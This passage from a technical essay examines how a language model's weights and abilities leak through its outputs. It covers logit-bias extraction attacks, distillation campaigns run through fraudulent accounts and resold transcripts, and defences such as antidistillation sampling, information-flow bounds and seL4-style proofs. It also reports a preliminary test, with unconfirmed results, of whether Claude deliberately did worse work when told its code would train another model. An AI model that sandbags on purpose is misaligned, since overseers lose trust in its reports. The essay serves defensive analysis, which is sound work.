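Carlini and colleagues' attack used only outputs that OpenAI's interface was designed to give. A server proved to satisfy delimited release with those outputs in $F$ would still have revealed the model's last layer. The remedy was to remove some of those outputs from $F$. This also strengthens the proof, because more pairs of models then agree on every permitted answer, and the server has to behave identically for both models in each such pair.

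Carlini and colleagues suggest forbidding requests that combine logit bias with log-probabilities, but estimate that this makes the attack only about ten times as expensive. Removing logit bias would stop the attack, but would hurt customers who use the setting to control what the model writes. Replacing it with a list of banned tokens would preserve some of these uses and still stop the attack, because a client that can only remove tokens cannot measure the gaps between their logits.

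The imaginary company is therefore right to combine the ban list with the rule against joint use. Approved customers can still slowly collect a partial list of log-probabilities by repeating a prompt many times and recording the value for each token the model picks. Tokens with a probability of one in a billion will almost never appear, but a high temperature makes them more common, so $F$ should cap the temperature too. Rounding to two decimal places adds errors that make the singular values harder to read. Neither measure proves that the attack fails.

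Other defences change the model's output instead of the interface. The provider can add noise to the logits, which makes the answers less useful, or attach extra columns to $W$ and feed them random numbers. Carlini and colleagues used such columns to make the small GPT-2 appear to have a width of 1,024 instead of 768. In a verified server, those random numbers would have to come from the seed.

A cap on the number of biased queries per prompt is harder to get right. The cap only helps if it is lower than the model's width, but if the owner bases it on the width, it reveals the width. The server would also have to count queries across all accounts.

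## Why does a confidentiality proof not prevent distillation?

The owner of a weight server could remove everything from $F$ except the text of the answer. But the answer still has to be useful to the customer, which also makes it a good training example for another model.

Distillation starts with a choice of prompts that cover the abilities the imitator wants, such as thousands of programming tasks. The imitator sends them to the model it wants to copy, the teacher, and saves the answers. It then trains its own model, the student, to predict each token of those answers. For a prompt $x$ with answer tokens $y_1, \dots, y_n$, training adjusts the student's weights $\phi$ to reduce

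$$L(\phi) = -\sum_{t=1}^{n} \ln p_\phi(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

If the student assigns a probability of 0.090 to a token that the teacher chose, that token adds 2.41 to the total. After training raises the probability to 0.665, the token adds only 0.41. Training on millions of tokens makes the student answer much like the teacher.

The teacher's weights $\theta$ don't appear in this formula, and no step of the procedure estimates them. The student can even have a different architecture. *Motivated reasoning can transfer through supervised distillation* (koghuashvili, 2026) reports a small experiment in which the teacher was a Qwen model trained to favour gambles that sometimes rationalised its choices. Students from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families all picked up the habit of rationalising when trained on its responses.

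A student can match the toy server's replies on the inputs a client needs without learning the weights. Suppose a client of version B only needs replies for inputs where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are whole numbers from 1 to 3. With weights $(3, -2)$, the server replies − to $(1, 2)$ and $(1, 3)$, and + to the other seven inputs. A student that learns the rule "− if $x_1$ is 1 and $x_2$ is at least 2, otherwise +" gets all nine right without estimating $w_1$ or $w_2$. It gets $(2, 4)$ wrong, but that input is outside the client's range.

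The theorem that the server reveals only $F$ remains true during distillation, because every answer the imitator saves is a value of $F$. Even the ideal box would not prevent distillation, because an imitator could train a model on its answers too.

### The limit in obfuscation theory

Cryptographers met a similar limit when they asked whether someone could publish a program without revealing how it works. Barak and colleagues (2001), in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs*, defined a strong version of this goal, virtual black-box obfuscation. An obfuscator turns a program $P$ into scrambled code $O(P)$ that computes the same function. It is secure if, for every efficient attacker $A$ who reads the code and outputs 0 or 1, there is an efficient simulator $S$ that does almost as well with queries alone:

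$$\big|\Pr[A(O(P)) = 1] - \Pr[S^{P} = 1]\big| \le \text{a negligible amount}.$$

The notation $S^P$ means that $S$ knows the program's size and can run $P$ on inputs of its choice, but cannot read its code.

Barak and colleagues proved that no obfuscator can ensure, for every program, that the scrambled code reveals no more than queries to the program would. Their counterexample uses programs that accept other programs as input. Anyone who has working code for one of these programs, however scrambled, can run it on itself and learn a fact that queries almost never reveal.

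For some functions, though, the definition is trivial to satisfy. A client needs only two queries to learn version A of the toy server completely. Publishing its weights would therefore count as secure obfuscation, because the simulator could recover them with two queries and then do whatever the attacker does. The definition guarantees only that the code reveals no more than queries do, so it does not protect a function that anyone can learn from queries.

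The weight server's guarantee has the same form, but the analogy is limited because "learn" here means recovering the function exactly on every input, whereas a student only approximates its teacher on the kinds of input it trained on. Nobody has shown that a client can learn a frontier model exactly, and the attacks on parameters in the previous section fall far short of that. The weight file therefore still contains information that distillation doesn't recover.

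The owner of a weight server can also count queries, charge for them and refuse them, whereas someone who holds an obfuscated program can run it as often as they like. If distilling a model cost as much as training one from scratch, the owner would be safe in practice, even though the function would still be learnable in the theoretical sense.

### The campaigns of 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026) accuses three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling Claude. By Anthropic's count, they generated over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. DeepSeek prompted Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning behind an answer it had already given. It also had Claude grade answers, which provides a training signal without supplying any text to imitate. When Anthropic released a new model during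 MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

OpenAI wrote to the US House committee on competition with China on 12 February. According to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*, the letter accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American labs' work. It also described Chinese companies' use of unauthorised resellers and a shift from collecting reasoning towards pipelines that also generate synthetic data, clean it and train on preferences. Just Security adds that OpenAI told the committee DeepSeek employees had developed ways around its access restrictions. The same day, Google reported a campaign of over 100,000 prompts aimed at Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English.

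The numbers had grown by September. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. According to CNA's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026), Anthropic accuses seven Chinese labs and attributes the largest campaign, which peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day, to Alibaba. The figures for Moonshot come from The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data*, which relays a Bloomberg report.

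| Anthropic's report | Accused firm | Exchanges | Fraudulent accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | DeepSeek | over 150,000 | about 24,000 for all three firms |
| February 2026 | Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | (as above) |
| February 2026 | MiniMax | over 13 million | (as above) |
| September 2026 | Alibaba | over 151 million, May to July | over 3,500 |
| September 2026 | Moonshot AI | over 23 million, May to July | 5,380 used to relay customers' requests |

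The US government has taken the companies' side. MeriTalk reports that three federal agencies said in a joint advisory on 8 September that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens since at least late 2024.

China has rejected the claims and threatened "countermeasures" if the United States uses them to contain Chinese development, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). The accused companies have mostly stayed silent. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax did not answer CNBC's requests for comment, according to a Romanian report, Adevărul's *Mii de conturi false, folosite pentru accesarea modelelor Anthropic*. But Moonshot has denied the claims about Kimi K3, and DeepSeek's researchers used a 2025 paper in *Nature* to answer earlier allegations.

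Outsiders can check very little of this. Anthropic says it identified the firms with high confidence from IP addresses, request metadata and infrastructure, and in some cases from what industry partners saw on their own platforms. Confirming the names or the counts would require those records. Even an accurate count of exchanges doesn't show how many were used in training, or how much they improved the resulting model. Researchers can test an openly published model for resemblance to Claude, but the resemblance could come from text Claude wrote that was on the public web.

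The accusers also have their own interests. Anthropic uses its findings to argue for export controls on chips. Computer Weekly points out that the same companies face accusations of training on other people's work without permission, and that Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a case over pirated books. This is a reason to want independent evidence, though it doesn't make the accusations false.

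### How much of a model comes from its teacher?

The September advisory, as quoted by CyberScoop, calls distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the Chinese companies' strategy. A White House memorandum in April was more restrained, saying that the copies do not reach the full capabilities of the originals, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that the memorandum also said the copies appear to match American models at a fraction of the cost.

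Controlled experiments give a better idea of what distillation contributes, though only for small models. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) compared distillation with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems many times and training makes its successful answers more likely. In almost every case, reinforcement learning alone gave better results on mathematics problems than distillation alone. Distillation followed by reinforcement learning worked best.

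Their explanation is that distillation increased the number of problems the student could solve at least once in many attempts, and reinforcement learning then made it solve them more reliably. So an imitator gets a better starting point from the teacher but still has to pay for expensive reinforcement learning. Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) likewise says that the student's abilities depend partly on the number of outputs collected and the computing power available. Javaheri and colleagues had the resources to run the combined training only on models of up to 3 billion parameters, and they tested only mathematics.

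The teacher's reasoning is often the most useful part of its output. *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026) describes a student trained to carry out tasks on websites. The student succeeded on 41.5% of tasks when its training data included the teacher's reasoning, and on 33.6% when it didn't. This supports the providers' decision to hide their models' reasoning, but the student still completed about a third of the tasks without being trained on that reasoning.

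In a study it described on 20 November 2026, OpenAI measured how much a teacher model's hidden reasoning helps a student model gain cyber abilities. It trained copies of one pretrained student on the teacher's work in programming and defensive cybersecurity. For the baseline, it used the final responses, reasoning summaries and tool interactions that customers normally see. It trained another copy with the teacher's exact reasoning in place of the summaries.

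According to OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026), a Spanish news report, the student that had seen the exact reasoning usually did better after the first round of training. After further training, it led only when both students could use the most computing power tested. With less, the student that had seen only summaries did better. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* identifies the further training as reinforcement learning and describes the result more favourably, as an advantage that "persisted at higher inference budgets".

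OpenAI concludes that protecting reasoning can limit the transfer of cyber abilities. That seems fair for an imitator who can spend heavily on computing power, but the study gives much less support for it at lower budgets. The study also measures only what exact reasoning adds to visible outputs. It can't show how much a student gains from the visible outputs alone, which an owner worried about distillation needs to know.

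Imitators can also replace the hidden reasoning with a reconstruction. *Learning Teacher Output Preferences from Final Responses for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) reports an experiment that did this for GPT-5.6-Luna, an OpenAI model that shows its answers but not its reasoning. A separate model wrote plausible reasoning to fit each visible answer. A student model trained on this invented reasoning and the answers scored 8.93 points higher on one mathematics test, and 6.40 points higher on another, than a student trained on the answers alone.

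The teacher's own reasoning may not be the best training material. In *TraceForge* (2026), student models improved slightly more when trained on reasoning in a style familiar to them than on the teacher's original reasoning, with the same questions and answers. The gains were 3.7 and 7.1 points.

### Making answers worse to learn from

A provider could instead try to alter its outputs so that they still help customers but teach a student badly. The best-known method, antidistillation sampling, changes the probabilities from which the teacher picks each token. Using a stand-in for the student, the provider estimates how much harm training on token $i$ would do, and calls this $\Delta_i$. It then samples from

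$$p'_i \propto e^{z_i/T + \lambda \Delta_i},$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the defence. Take the three-token model with logits 2, 1 and 0 at temperature 1, and suppose $\lambda\Delta_i$ is 1.5 for the second token and zero for the others. The second token's probability rises from 0.245 to 0.592, so the model now picks it more often than the token it would otherwise prefer. Customers get the same altered text as imitators do.

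Javaheri and colleagues tested this defence at three strengths, which cut the teacher's own performance by 10%, 30% and 86%. The students did worse immediately after distillation, but after reinforcement learning, those exposed to the two weaker versions had almost caught up with a student whose teacher had no defence. They also did better than a student trained with reinforcement learning alone. Only the strongest version did lasting harm to the student's performance, and at that strength the teacher itself performed badly. Even a 10% loss in the teacher's performance would probably be too much for a commercial service.

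A student can also give more weight to some of the teacher's reasoning than to the rest. *The Distillation Game* (2026) tests defences against such a student, which favours clean reasoning over faulty reasoning in the paper's examples. The paper also examines a defence called PoE, which makes the teacher's reasoning shorter and more polished, usually keeping the full logic of the solution but removing most of the hesitation and backtracking.

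Training a student on truncated reasoning can make it worse than training it on none. In the web-agent experiments, cutting each block of reasoning to 500 or 250 characters reduced the student's success rate to 31.0% or 26.8%, below the 33.6% it reached without reasoning. An imitator who noticed this could delete the truncated text before training, which would bring the student back to 33.6%.

Summaries are already widely used and have a similar weakness. Javaheri and colleagues took the summaries and answers that Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 3.6 give to ordinary customers, and had a weak model expand them into full reasoning. For the Claude and GPT models, they also had the original reasoning for comparison. After reinforcement learning, student models trained on the expanded summaries did about as well as those trained on the originals. An imitator working from summaries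 still has to do some extra processing, but this takes little compute compared with the reinforcement learning.

Javaheri and colleagues see a general problem behind these results, which is that a customer who asks for a proof needs its steps, and those steps can also train a student model. They think refusing all queries in a field can make sense when the danger is great enough, and cite Claude Fable 5's refusal to answer cybersecurity queries, which reportedly foiled one attempt at distillation. The weight server would do this by removing the field from $F$, which would also deny those answers to every legitimate customer who works in that field.

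Anthropic said in February that it was developing safeguards to make Claude's outputs less useful for distillation without making them worse for customers. Some users have since suspected Claude of deliberately doing poor work on AI research. unwire.hk's *Claude Code 獲告知程式碼用於訓練新模型 會故意搞破壞？* (2026), a Hong Kong news report, describes Xinya Du's preliminary test of this suspicion. Claude's success rate at speeding up GPU programs fell from 92% to 69% when Claude was told that its code would train a new model and that nobody would review it. The gap narrowed in a larger repeat, so it is unclear whether the drop was real. Claude also fixed the planted error in all 81 runs of a debugging task. The test therefore doesn't confirm the suspicion. It also can't show whether Anthropic's safeguards work, because nobody trained a student model on Claude's outputs.

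A verifier could prove that a server applies any of these alterations exactly as specified, since they would be part of $F$. Experiments are needed to find out whether a student can learn from the altered text, and the answer may change when imitators find a better training method.

### Buying other people's conversations

A provider can also limit how much each account may collect. This would hamper a campaign like the one Anthropic attributes to Alibaba, which averaged up to about 43,000 exchanges per account. It would do less against the campaigns reported in February, which averaged about 700 per account, because one busy customer could plausibly generate that many.

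The imitator can avoid the limits by buying records of other people's conversations. A company that runs a writing or programming service on top of Claude has its customers' prompts and Claude's answers, and can sell them. According to The Free Press Journal, Anthropic alleges that the Chinese company SenseTime trained on Claude transcripts from such vendors. If 100,000 people each had 200 ordinary conversations, the combined records would hold at least 20 million exchanges, more than the total in Anthropic's February report. No account would have exceeded a reasonable limit, and the buyer wouldn't need an account.

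Classifiers that look for suspicious prompts are unlikely to help either, because these prompts came from people who wanted the answers. The buyer cannot choose the prompts, so the collection is less focused, but it contains examples of the work that customers pay for. The records usually lack the model's hidden reasoning, but the experiment with GPT-5.6-Luna suggests that a buyer could reconstruct something useful from the answers.

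Other methods fall between buying records and running fake accounts. Anthropic says that one reseller's network managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests. It also alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek used fake accounts to pass their own users' live conversations to Claude and trained on the replies.

Javaheri and colleagues recommend defences that examine many related queries together, but concede that imitators make the relation hard to see by spreading their queries over many accounts. If an imitator buys records from a provider's customers instead, the queries in them may have no relation to detect until after the sale. A provider can forbid its business customers to sell their records, but it has to enforce the ban through contracts and courts because the sale happens after the answers have left the server.

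## Can the leak through outputs be bounded in bits?

Each answer has a limited length, so it can carry only a limited amount of information about the weights. Quantitative information flow, the branch of security research that measures leaks in bits, uses this fact to bound how much the outputs can reveal.

The theory treats a program as a channel that takes in a secret, here the weights $\theta$, and produces an observation $o$. The channel is defined by $P(o \mid \theta)$, the probability of each observation for each possible secret. The toy server uses no randomness, so these probabilities are all 0 or 1. The theory also requires $P(\theta)$, the client's beliefs about the weights before sending any queries.

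Shannon entropy measures the client's uncertainty, roughly as the average number of yes-or-no questions it would take to pin down the secret:

$$H(\theta) = \sum_\theta P(\theta) \log_2 \frac{1}{P(\theta)}.$$

The Shannon leakage is this uncertainty minus the average uncertainty that remains after the observation. Geoffrey Smith, in *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow* (2009), proposes a different measure, based on the chance of guessing the whole secret in one try. Before the observation, the best guess is the most likely secret, so the chance is $V = \max_\theta P(\theta)$. Afterwards, the average chance is

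$$V' = \sum_o \max_\theta P(\theta)\, P(o \mid \theta),$$

and the min-entropy leakage is $\log_2 (V'/V)$. A leak of one bit doubles the attacker's chance.

If the weights in version B are equally likely to be any of the 81 pairs of whole numbers from −4 to 4, the query $(1, 0)$ returns + for 45 pairs and − for the other 36.

| Measure | Before the reply | After the reply | Leak |
|---|---|---|---|
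| Shannon uncertainty | 6.34 bits | 5.35 bits | 0.99 bits |
| Chance of guessing the pair | 1/81 | 2/81 | 1 bit |

The two measures nearly agree because the reply splits the pairs almost evenly. Geoffrey Smith gives an example where they differ widely. Suppose the secret is a random 64-bit number. One program publishes the whole secret if it is divisible by 8, and otherwise publishes the number 1. Another always publishes the last nine bits. The first program reveals the secret one time in eight, while an attacker who sees the second's output has a $2^{-55}$ chance of guessing the secret in one try. Yet the Shannon leakage is 8.17 bits for the first and 9 for the second, which makes the first look slightly safer. The min-entropy leakage is about 61 bits for the first and 9 for the second.

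Min-entropy leakage is the better choice for a weight server, where one success is enough, but it is still an average over the possible secrets. Earlier, version B's replies to five queries left $(3, -2)$ as the only possible pair. If the client sends those queries as a fixed list, they can produce nine different sequences of replies across the 81 pairs. The client's average chance of guessing correctly is then 9/81, or 11%, and the leakage is $\log_2 9 \approx 3.17$ bits. But an owner whose weights are $(3, -2)$ loses all 6.34 bits.

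### Counting the possible transcripts

Computing the leakage exactly requires $P(o \mid \theta)$ for every possible set of weights, which is hopeless for a large model. An upper limit is much easier to get. Since no probability exceeds 1,

$$V' = \sum_o \max_\theta P(\theta)\, P(o \mid \theta) \;\le\; \sum_o \max_\theta P(\theta) = N V,$$

where $N$ is the number of different observations the client could end up with. The leakage is therefore at most $\log_2 N$ bits. This holds whatever the client believed beforehand, and it holds for sampled answers too. *Model Counting Modulo Theories* (2015) proves the same limit for Shannon leakage.

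For a conversation, the observation is the whole transcript. A client may choose each query after reading the earlier replies, but once the client has settled on a strategy, the replies determine everything that follows. If each reply can take at most $M$ values, then $n$ replies allow at most $M^n$ transcripts, and

$$\text{leakage} \le \log_2 M^n = n \log_2 M.$$

A client can get closer to this limit by choosing its queries cleverly, but can't exceed it. Choosing queries at random doesn't raise the limit either, because the client's random choices don't depend on the weights.

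Some kinds of query leak far less than the limit. Geoffrey Smith compares guessing a password with a binary search, in which each reply shows whether the secret is larger than a chosen number. Each query gets one of two replies in both cases. But $k$ password guesses can produce only $k + 1$ different transcripts, because the guessing ends at the first success, whereas $k$ comparisons can produce $2^k$. A million password guesses therefore leak at most 20 bits, while a million comparisons in a binary search, which Version B resembles, could leak a million.

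### From tokens to terabytes

With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, one of which marks the end of the answer, each token carries at most

$$\log_2 100{,}000 \approx 16.6 \text{ bits}.$$

Suppose the weights fill 1 terabyte, or $8 \times 10^{12}$ bits, and are incompressible, meaning that the client considers every possible file equally likely. Getting the whole file takes at least

$$\frac{8 \times 10^{12}}{16.6} \approx 4.8 \times 10^{11} \text{ tokens}.$$

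A real file may compress somewhat, and a thief who accepts half the precision needs only half as many tokens. Within those assumptions, the bound holds even if a compromised server hides weight data in the wording of its outputs, as long as only the tokens get out.

The bound also depends on $F$. The imaginary company gives approved customers the chosen token's log-probability to two decimal places. If the values run from 0 to −20, there are about 2,000 possible values, which add about 11 bits per token. An interface that returned all 100,000 logits at two bytes each could release 1.6 million bits per token, and the minimum number of tokens needed to leak the whole file would fall from 480 billion to 5 million. The count is reliable only if the server satisfies delimited release. Otherwise, the count might miss information released through an error message or an extra field.

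Honest answers reveal less than the maximum. If a client thinks the server is equally likely to hold either of the two models with logits 2, 1, 0 and 0, 1, 2, one sampled token leaks 0.36 bits about which model it holds by Shannon's measure and 0.66 bits by min-entropy. The counting bound for three possible tokens is 1.58 bits. Much of the variation in the answer comes from the seed and carries no information about the weights. If the client knows the seed, the Shannon leakage rises to 0.82 bits, which is an argument for keeping seeds secret.

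Now take the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic reported in February, and assume 1,000 tokens in each. The most they could carry is

$$1.6 \times 10^{10} \times 16.6 \approx 2.7 \times 10^{11} \text{ bits} \approx 33 \text{ gigabytes}.$$

That is about 3% of the 1-terabyte model. Nobody could have reconstructed an incompressible 1-terabyte file from those answers, with any amount of computing power. But 16 billion tokens of good answers might well be enough to train a useful student. A student with 8 billion parameters at two bytes each takes up 16 gigabytes, so the bound doesn't rule out that the answers determine all its weights.

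### What a bit is worth

The bound treats all bits as equally valuable, which an imitator does not. Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues (2012), in *Measuring information leakage using generalized gain functions*, introduced g-leakage to deal with this. A gain function $g(w, \theta)$ gives the attacker's benefit from making the guess $w$ when the secret is $\theta$, on a scale from 0 to 1. The guess can be anything useful, such as part of the secret or a value close to it. The attacker's best expected gain before seeing anything is

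$$V_g = \max_w \sum_\theta P(\theta)\, g(w, \theta).$$

The expected gain after the observation, $V_g'$, is the same quantity computed with the client's updated beliefs and averaged over the possible observations. The g-leakage is $\log_2 (V_g'/V_g)$. If the attacker gains 1 for guessing the secret exactly and 0 otherwise, the g-leakage equals the min-entropy leakage.

The client of version B that only needs the replies for inputs from 1 to 3 guesses a list of nine signs and gains 1 if they are all correct. Of the 81 pairs of weights, 29 produce + on all nine inputs and 26 produce − on all nine. So the client can answer "always +" without sending a query and be right 29 times in 81. After the single query $(1, 1)$, it knows whether to answer "always +" or "always −".

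| Goal | Chance before | Chance after one reply | Leak | Increase in chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess both weights | 1.2% | 2.5% | 1 bit | 1.2 points |
| Match all nine replies | 35.8% | 67.9% | 0.92 bits | 32.1 points |

The leaks in bits are nearly equal, but the client who wants a working copy gains far more. *Additive and multiplicative notions of leakage, and their capacities* (Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, 2014) therefore also subtracts the two values instead of dividing them. In its example, a program reveals one password at random from a file of 1,000 ten-bit passwords. The chance of guessing the whole file rises from $2^{-10000}$ to $2^{-9990}$, and the chance of guessing one user's password, where the attacker picks the user, rises from $2^{-10}$ to 1. Both are leaks of 10 bits, although only the second matters. If the gain function is in money, the difference is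 the attack's expected profit before costs.

The counting bound still applies because, for any gain function, g-leakage is at most the largest possible min-entropy leakage. But the bound is little help in protecting abilities. An imitator whose expected gain was 0.001 before the first query needs only 10 bits to reach the maximum of 1, and one token can carry 16.6 bits, so no realistic limit on output volume could rule that out.

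A better bound would require a gain function for copied abilities, and no accepted one exists. It would need a list of tasks and a weight for each, and a law firm and a chip designer would weight them differently. It would also need a baseline, since a competitor's model has many of the same abilities before it is trained on any answers. The value of the answers also depends on how much reinforcement learning the imitator can pay for.

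A deeper problem is that the theory assumes an attacker with unlimited computing power. Given similar training data and the training recipe, such an attacker could train an equally good model without seeing any of the original model's answers. The answers might then give the attacker almost no information, measured in bits, even though they would save a real competitor a great deal of computing. Geoffrey Smith listed combining the information and computational viewpoints as valuable but challenging future work.

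### Differential privacy for the weights

Another way to limit the leak is to add randomness to the answers. Differential privacy, which researchers developed for databases about people, requires that changing one record barely affects the probability of any result. For databases $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record, and any set $S$ of results,

$$P(\text{result in } S \mid D) \le e^{\varepsilon}\, P(\text{result in } S \mid D').$$

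A small $\varepsilon$ means strong protection. AI developers usually apply this protection to the training data. *A Framework for Understanding Model Extraction Attack and Defense* (2022) points out that protecting a finished model is a separate goal.

Alvim, Andrés and colleagues (2011), in *Differential Privacy*, connect the definition to bits. For $u$ records with $v$ possible values each, the min-entropy leakage is at most

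$$u \log_2 \frac{v e^{\varepsilon}}{v - 1 + e^{\varepsilon}}.$$

If the whole weight file counts as one record, $u$ is 1 and $v$ is very large, so the limit is about $1.44\varepsilon$ bits for everything the client ever sees. With $\varepsilon = 1$, the answers would reveal almost nothing about the weights.

They would also be worthless, as shown by the same comparison with all-zero weights that ruled out plain noninterference. The all-zero model has a $100{,}000^{-20} = 10^{-100}$ chance of writing a particular correct answer of 20 tokens. With $\varepsilon = 1$, the trained model's chance can be at most about 2.7 times as high. For the trained model to write the answer almost every time, $\varepsilon$ has to be about 230, which gives a leakage limit of 332 bits. The counting bound gives the same limit for 20 tokens, so differential privacy does not improve on it.

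The owner could accept a weaker guarantee that treats each weight as its own record. Changing one weight in a trillion usually has little effect on the answers, so a small $\varepsilon$ is more plausible. But the limit on the leak then grows with the number of weights. For a trillion two-byte weights and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, it is 1.8 gigabytes. The guarantee would hide the value of any single weight, which an imitator doesn't need to know.

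A client can also average out noise. If version A adds random noise to each score, repeating a query 10,000 times and averaging the replies makes the error 100 times smaller. Differential privacy accounts for this by adding up the $\varepsilon$ of every query, so the total grows until the guarantee is meaningless or the server has to stop answering. *Mitigating Query-Flooding Parameter Duplication Attack on Regression Models with High-Dimensional Gaussian Mechanism* (2020) reports that one early defence of this kind, for models with two possible answers, still allowed an extraction rate of nearly 90% after many queries.

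### Attempts to bound language-model interfaces

Recent work has tried to measure leaks from language models directly, mostly for secrets other than the weights. In *Bits Leaked per Query*, Kaneko and Baldwin (2025) study attackers who want a model's hidden instructions, a reply it should refuse to give, or text it was supposed to forget. They estimate $I$, the Shannon information in bits that each query reveals about the attacker's target, and claim that an attacker who accepts an error rate of $\varepsilon$ needs at least $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)/I$ queries. In their experiments, attackers needed about a thousand queries when they saw only the answer, about a hundred when they also saw logits, and a few dozen when they saw the model's full reasoning.

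The experiments support the claim that attacks generally need fewer queries when more of the output is visible, but the theorem is too strong as stated. Suppose the secret is one bit and a single answer reveals it. The leakage is 1 bit per query, so for an error rate of one in a thousand the formula gives a minimum of ten queries, although one is enough.

A second formula in the paper, for a secret with $K$ equally likely values and independent queries, does hold:

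$$n \ge \frac{(1 - \varepsilon)\log_2 K - 1}{I}.$$

This bound is weak for the 1-terabyte file if the attacker would settle for a 1% chance of success. If each token is a query that leaks 16.6 bits, the bound shows only that the attacker needs at least 4.8 billion tokens. Under the min-entropy version of the counting bound, the attacker needs practically all 480 billion, because accepting a 1% chance instead of certainty reduces the number of bits needed by only 6.6.

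*Beyond Indistinguishability* (Liu, Evans and Xiong, 2026) measures leakage in queries instead of bits. An interface meets its definition if every client needs at least $2^b$ queries on average to make the interface emit a protected passage of $l$ tokens from the training data. With $b = 20$, that is about a million queries, which a provider can compare with its account limits. The paper also shows that training with differential privacy doesn't ensure this. Differential privacy limits how much including a passage in the training data raises the probability that the model outputs it, but a passage from a famous book may be likely anyway. A similar definition for copied abilities would have to specify what counts as a copy, which brings back the problem of the gain function.

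Of the attempts to bound this leak, *Towards Distillation-Resistant Large Language Models* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) deals most directly with distillation. It measures how much a model's logits reveal about the prompt beyond what the correct next token reveals, and trains a matrix that alters the logits to reduce this quantity. The paper reports that students learn much less from the altered logits while the teacher stays accurate. But the quantity is a poor guide to what an imitator can learn overall, because it falls to zero when the logits show only the correct token, and a student can still train on that token.

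Leakage can be measured directly in bits when the secret is small. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) places a secret number in a model's prompt and estimates how much the model's ordinary outputs reveal about it. A two-digit number starts with 6.64 bits of uncertainty. In the worst cases found, the outputs reduced this to 2.06 bits for Claude Opus and 0.54 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but only to 6.62 for GPT-5.4 nano. Requests for lists of numbers leaked the most, and open-ended prompts leaked almost nothing.

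An experimenter can run such a test with many different secret numbers and see how the outputs change. The same test for weights would require many independently trained frontier models, and the owner usually has only one. No published work appears to give a tighter bound on what answers reveal about a language model's weights than the one obtained by counting the possible transcripts.

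## What have machine-checked confidentiality proofs achieved?

The counting bound holds only if the server sends nothing beyond what $F$ permits. Proving that requires a chain of reasoning from the definition of $F$ to the running code. Researchers have built comparable proofs for operating-system kernels, hypervisors (the software that runs several virtual machines on one computer) and small security devices. In each case, a proof checker or an automatic solver verified the reasoning, so readers don't have to trust the mathematicians.

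### From a model down to the code

A proof usually starts with an abstract model, which describes the system as a machine that moves from state to state and omits details such as how the code arranges its memory. Researchers state a noninterference theorem about this model and reduce it to conditions on single steps, called unwinding conditions. They then show that the code refines the model.

Take version B of the toy server and add a status page that shows how many queries it has answered. The administrator who reads the page should learn nothing about the weights. The server can take four kinds of step: load the weights, accept a query, compute the reply, and send it. A run can contain any number of steps, so nobody can check every run. Instead, write $s \sim t$ if the states $s$ and $t$ show the same count. If a step takes $s$ to $s'$ and $t$ to $t'$, the prover has to show that

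$$\text{if } s \sim t, \text{ then } s' \sim t'.$$

The first three kinds of step do not change the count, and sending a reply adds one to it, whatever the weights are. Checking these four cases proves the theorem for runs of any length, because each step starts where the last one ended.

Now suppose the programmer counts only the + replies. The query $(1, 1)$ gives + with the weights $(3, -2)$ and − with $(3, -4)$, so sending the reply raises the count in one run but not the other. The check for that step fails, so the programmer can see where the leak is.

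In a real system, a condition may fail only in states the system can never reach. The people writing the proof then need to rule out those states with invariants, which are facts that hold in every reachable state. Finding and proving invariants can take longer than the security argument.

Refinement doesn't preserve every kind of noninterference, as the 0, 1 or $h$ example showed, so a proof must use a version that refinement preserves. In practice, the formal model must not leave open any choice whose result an observer can see.

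### seL4

seL4 is a microkernel, a small operating-system core that handles memory, scheduling and messages and leaves everything else to ordinary programs. Murray, Matichuk and colleagues, in *seL4* (2013), proved that its 8,830 lines of C enforce an information-flow policy. To their knowledge, nobody had done this before for the code of a general-purpose kernel. The closest earlier proof, for a commercial system called INTEGRITY-178B, applied to a handwritten model that only informal argument connected to the code.

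Whoever sets up the system divides its programs into partitions and decides which partitions may send information to which. In a small example from the paper, partition 2 can read a page of partition 1's memory, and partition 1 can send notifications to partition 2. Information may therefore flow from 1 to 2, but not from 2 to 1. The proof assumes that all the programs are malicious, work together, and know the kernel's code and configuration.

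The theorem is a form of nonleakage, von Oheimb's notion. Let $s$ and $t$ be two states the system can reach, and let $s'$ and $t'$ be any states it can be in $n$ steps later. Write $s \sim_p t$ if the two states look the same to partition $p$. Then

$$\text{if } s \sim_{\text{sched}} t \text{ and } s \sim_u t \text{ for every } u \text{ in } \text{sources}(n, s, p), \text{ then } s' \sim_p t'.$$

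The set $\text{sources}(n, s, p)$ contains $p$ itself and every partition that the policy allows to influence $p$ during those $n$ steps, directly or through other partitions. If the set for the status page does not include the partition that holds the weights, changing the weights never changes the page.

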